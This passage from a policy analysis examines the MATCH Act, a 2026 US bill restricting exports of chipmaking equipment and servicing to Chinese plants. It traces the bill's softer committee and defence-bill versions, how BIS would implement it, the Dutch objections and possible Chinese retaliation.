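The second restriction covered particular plants. BIS would have to refuse licences for any item subject to US export rules if it was going to a plant that makes advanced chips, to a Chinese toolmaker, or to any plant of SMIC, CXMT, YMTC, Huawei or Hua Hong. A plant would count if one of these companies had ever owned it, or if its owner had a joint venture or research agreement with one of them. This went much further than the suspended Affiliates Rule. If Huawei sold a plant to unlisted owners, as it sold Honor, the plant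 would stay restricted.

The bill spared existing plants in China that belong to foreign companies, such as the South Korean memory makers.

BIS would also have to refuse licences for servicing at the restricted plants. The definition of servicing included repairs, calibration, software updates, training and remote help, so a Dutch engineer could not legally talk a Chinese technician through a fault by video.

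Allies would have 150 days to adopt matching controls. Consider ASML's 1980i, an immersion machine that many Chinese factories can still buy:

1. BIS and the State Department ask the Dutch government to restrict the machine for all of China.
2. If it hasn't done so by the deadline, they name the Netherlands in a list for Congress.
3. BIS claims jurisdiction over machines shipped from the Netherlands.
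4. ASML needs an American licence to sell a 1980i to China, even if it has a Dutch one, and BIS refuses.

The third step has a very broad legal basis. The usual test requires 25 percent controlled American content, but under the bill any amount above zero would be enough, as would a single chip made with American technology. BIS could also restrict suppliers, for instance by forbidding Cymer in California to provide light sources for ASML machines going to China.

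### Softer versions

Baumgartner rewrote the bill before the House Foreign Affairs Committee took it up on 22 April (U.S. House of Representatives, *Amendment in the Nature of a Substitute to H.R. 8170*, 2026). In June he offered another version as an amendment to the defence bill (U.S. House of Representatives, *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33*, 2026).

| | Original, April | Committee substitute, April | Defence bill amendment, June |
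|---|---|---|---|
| Time for allies to match US rules | 150 days | 240 days | 240 days |
| Possible extension | 90 days | 60 days | 60 days |
| Licences for restricted tools | Denial | Presumption of denial | Presumption of denial |
| Servicing at restricted plants | Licence needed, with a policy of denial | Licence needed | Licence needed |
| Chipmakers singled out | SMIC, CXMT, YMTC, Huawei, Hua Hong | SMIC, CXMT, YMTC | SMIC, CXMT, YMTC |
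| Minimum list of equipment | Four named kinds, everything that already needs a licence for China, and a longer list that officials could shorten | Entries 3B001 and 3B002, older immersion machines, and equipment already under a presumption of denial | Entries 3B001 and 3B002, and older immersion machines |

The later versions no longer name kinds of tools and instead rely on the existing control list. Tom's Hardware reported that the blanket ban on cryogenic etchers was gone but the core of the bill was intact. The core is intact for lithography. Both later versions remove the alignment test from the entry that covers the 1970i and 1980i, so every immersion machine with a resolution of 45 nm or less would still be restricted for all of China.

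The change matters more for HBM. The hypothetical Plant X ordered etchers just slow enough to escape the control list. The original bill would have stopped that order without intelligence about the buyer, because it covered all tools for etching through-silicon vias. The later versions keep the list's speed threshold, so to stop the order, BIS would have to learn about it or add slower etchers to the list.

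Removing Hua Hong's name would benefit only its older plants, because its 7 nm site would still be restricted as an advanced plant.

The June version also requires officials to consult allies when they choose equipment, and allows them to certify an ally's controls to Congress in confidence. Confidentiality could suit a government like the Dutch one, which stopped EUV sales in 2019 without announcing a ban.

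The defence bill struggled that summer for reasons that had little to do with chips. *House Passes $1.15 Trillion Defense Spending Bill* (Lee, 2026) reported that the House approved its version by 216 votes to 212 on 22 July, with most Democrats opposed because of the war in Iran. Senate Democrats had blocked their chamber's version the week before. The chip measures had broader support, and the Senate's managers were already planning to add all three, according to *Chips bills poised for NDAA ride* (Office of Senator Banks, 2026). *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026) reported that the last approval came on 3 December from Tim Scott, who chairs the Senate Banking Committee.

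On 8 December, IO+'s *U.S. law affecting ASML may be postponed until 2027* (2026) reported that the MATCH Act might miss the defence bill. Senator Ruben Gallego, a Democrat, had called the act too broad. The bill's text, released later that day, included it. Chris McGuire told Reuters that the final version was softer than the original but would still ban the use of American technology in exports of several critical tools that China can now buy (Shepardson and Freifeld, *US House set to consider defense bill with new China chip restrictions*, 2026).

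McGuire's description would fit the June version, but the negotiators may have changed it further. Reuters doesn't list the tools or give the deadline for allies. The June provisions are therefore a guide to how the law would work, but the final deadlines and exceptions could differ.

### What BIS would have to do

Under the June text, BIS and the State Department, coordinating with the Departments of Energy and Defense, would have to:

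- review within 90 days which equipment and which plants in China need controls;
- certify within 240 days that every allied supplier country has equivalent controls, or name the countries that don't.

The Commerce Secretary would have to restrict all listed American equipment by the same deadline and extend US controls to equipment from the named countries. BIS would then send is-informed letters to the heads of all affected foreign toolmakers. Unlike the Hua Hong letters, these would describe a published rule, so no company would have to guess what its competitors had received.

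BIS could add any tool or component that no country of concern makes in high volume and at comparable quality. The countries of concern are China, Iran, North Korea, Russia and any other D:5 country that the Secretary of State designates. The bill suggests that BIS consider DUV light sources, optics, lasers and the electrostatic chucks that hold a wafer in place. BIS would also keep its powers to send letters and list companies, so it could still act earlier or go further than the law requires when it has intelligence about a buyer.

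The bill would give officials much less room to delay or relax controls than to tighten them. The Commerce Secretary could extend the allies' deadline once, by up to 60 days, after certifying that an ally was taking "concrete, verifiable steps" towards matching controls. Officials could lift American controls on a country that had matched them. If they later found that the country had weakened its controls, even if only by granting licences too freely, they would have to restore the American controls within 60 days.

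An administration that disliked the law would still have some room:

- BIS could still approve some sales under a presumption of denial. The original policy of denial left much less room for that.
- Officials would decide for themselves whether an ally's different rules had the "same practical effect" as American ones.
- One clause says that nothing in the law directs officials to impose unilateral controls that allies don't match in practice. It is meant to protect American toolmakers, but an administration could cite it as a reason to wait.
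- The law would have the same exemption from ordinary judicial review as other export controls. If BIS missed a deadline, a company or a member of Congress would have little chance of enforcing it in court.

### Harder to trade away, slower to correct

In 2025 the administration gave up two controls in negotiations with China, each after about six weeks. The MATCH Act would make it harder to give up controls on chipmaking equipment. ChinaTalk's *Will the MATCH Act Change Chip Controls?* argues that the act would set a minimum level of controls for future talks, as the Taiwan Relations Act of 1979 did for American arms sales to Taiwan.

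The April and June versions of the bill would all expire after five years, so ChinaTalk overstates its permanence when it describes the controls as carved in stone. Among the goods China can't buy today, the bill would mainly protect the control on EUV machines, which come under 3B001. It would not protect the HBM control, and it would not have saved either of the controls that the administration gave up, since one covered design software and the other covered subsidiaries in general.

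Baumgartner told Reuters that the act would keep the world's most advanced chipmaking equipment from being sold to China. The Dutch already refuse to sell EUV machines to China, so this part of the law would be a safeguard in case a future Dutch government granted a licence. BIS would then have to intervene. The act's immediate effect would be on older immersion machines.

Putting technical details into law makes mistakes harder to fix. The minimum list refers to the control list as it stood on 1 January 2026. BIS could add equipment itself if an entry turned out to be too narrow, but only Congress could remove an entry that was too broad.

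That will matter if China learns to make some of the listed tools. According to ChinaTalk, Chinese etching and deposition tools are already at or near the level needed for advanced chips. Once a Chinese factory can buy an equally good machine at home, restricting the American one mostly costs an American company a sale. Officials could consider this before adding a new tool, but it would not remove a tool from the minimum list.

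BIS could still license such a sale under the presumption of denial, but an administration could also grant licences as part of a trade deal. The original bill was much stricter on both counts. Congress can't easily ban one kind of licence and keep the other, because they differ in the administration's reason for granting them. It could require BIS to report and explain each approval, which would at least make any such trade visible.

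A law is also slow to take effect. If the President signs the MATCH Act on 31 December 2026, the 240 days will end on 28 August 2027, or on 27 October with the extension. By August, Chinese buyers will have had almost 17 months to prepare since the bill was introduced. They had about nine months' warning of the HBM rule and used that time to buy millions of stacks.

ASML sold China about 90 immersion machines in 2024. At that rate, Chinese factories would receive about 60 in 240 days and 75 in 300. They may be buying fewer now, but the deadline gives them a reason to hurry. Only the 60-day extension requires a report on how officials are preventing stockpiling. For the first 240 days, BIS would have to rely on its existing powers, which don't cover most machines that ASML ships from the Netherlands.

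### Engineers and spare parts

The limits on servicing could matter more than those on new machines, because China already has many machines in use. ChinaTalk writes that ASML and Tokyo Electron keep full-time staff at Chinese factories to calibrate machines and replace parts, and that some experts think the machines would stop working within a year without those staff.

ChinaTalk itself doubts that Chinese factories would stop. Most of the field engineers are Chinese and would stay in the country, where a factory could hire them at a higher salary. China could get parts for some tools from unauthorised suppliers.

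Lithography machines would be harder to keep running. Their lasers wear out, and ASML's usual suppliers are Cymer and the Japanese company Gigaphoton. RSLaser in Beijing might be able to provide replacement lasers, but ChinaTalk found nobody who could confidently predict the outcome. If the ASML machines failed, Chinese toolmakers could not replace them soon because they produce so few lithography machines.

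The effect would also depend on BIS, because the later versions require a licence for servicing but do not require BIS to deny applications. An administration could therefore block most foreign maintenance at these plants or approve nearly all of it.

### The Dutch objection

The Dutch government says it should decide what Dutch companies export. IO+ reported that its trade minister, Sjoerdsma, planned to be in Washington on 9 and 10 December to argue against the law. He and the prime minister, Jetten, had promised to do everything they could to stop it. Maroš Šefčovič, the EU's trade commissioner, also said allies should agree on export restrictions through consultation.

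For ASML, the main cost would be lost sales. IO+ puts Chinese customers at about a fifth of ASML's net revenue and writes that the company may no longer be able to serve them. But the June version would let ASML keep selling and servicing dry DUV machines at plants that make only older chips, because those machines would stay off the minimum list, unless the plant belonged to a restricted company or BIS extended the list. ASML would lose its sales of immersion machines to Chinese companies and would need licences to maintain machines at places like SMIC.

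The bill's supporters reply that current rules already treat companies unequally. FDD Action argues that American toolmakers face tougher rules than Dutch and Japanese rivals, while Beijing uses front companies to get around restrictions on named companies. TrendForce also finds that American suppliers generally face stricter limits, and the 2024 sales figures support the complaint.

This is a good argument for common rules, but it doesn't establish that Washington should impose them. The United States chose to restrict its own companies first. The Dutch could answer that they already block sales of EUV machines and ASML's best immersion machines to China, at some cost to the company. Supporters' best response is that after years of negotiation, China can still buy the 1980i and get most servicing, and every further year adds machines that nobody can take back. The Senate version of the bill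 accepted part of the Dutch view, calling a diplomatic agreement with positive incentives the best path.

Forcing allies to follow American export controls has failed before. In 1982 the Reagan administration ordered American companies and their European subsidiaries to stop work on a Soviet gas pipeline. European governments told the companies to carry on, and Reagan withdrew the order a few months later. ChinaTalk argues that the MATCH Act is less risky, because Washington has been negotiating for years and the Dutch and Japanese already tolerate American jurisdiction over tools shipped from third countries. But accepting American rules for a machine shipped from the Netherlands would be a much bigger concession than accepting them for one shipped from Malaysia.

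Washington would also find it hard to carry out its most serious threat. If ASML disobeyed, the United States could in theory cut it off from American parts, but that would disrupt production of the EUV machines that TSMC uses to make chips for American companies. A fine is more plausible, and ASML would probably obey well before then because it depends on American parts and customers. Cooperation might suffer in other ways. For example, the Dutch might be slower to act on private American warnings about particular buyers, which BIS depends on them to do.

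### Chinese retaliation

In July, when the three chip measures looked likely to be added to the defence bill, Beijing denounced them as a threat to global supply chains (Chow, *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*, 2026). Rare earths are still its most obvious means of retaliation, and the trade truce expires in January.

ChinaTalk suggests that a law might provoke less retaliation than a presidential decision because the President could tell Beijing that Congress had left him no choice. It cites a 1974 law that denied the Soviet Union normal trade terms and says there was little backlash. But Moscow cancelled its trade agreement with the United States in response, which weakens the example. Trump would also have to sign the defence bill, and Beijing may not care much which part of the government acted.

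The law would give the Netherlands and Japan about eight months to decide whether to adopt the controls themselves, and China could also use that time to threaten them instead of Washington. A Dutch government facing a cutoff of rare earths might prefer to refuse and let BIS impose the rule, so it could tell Beijing the decision was American.
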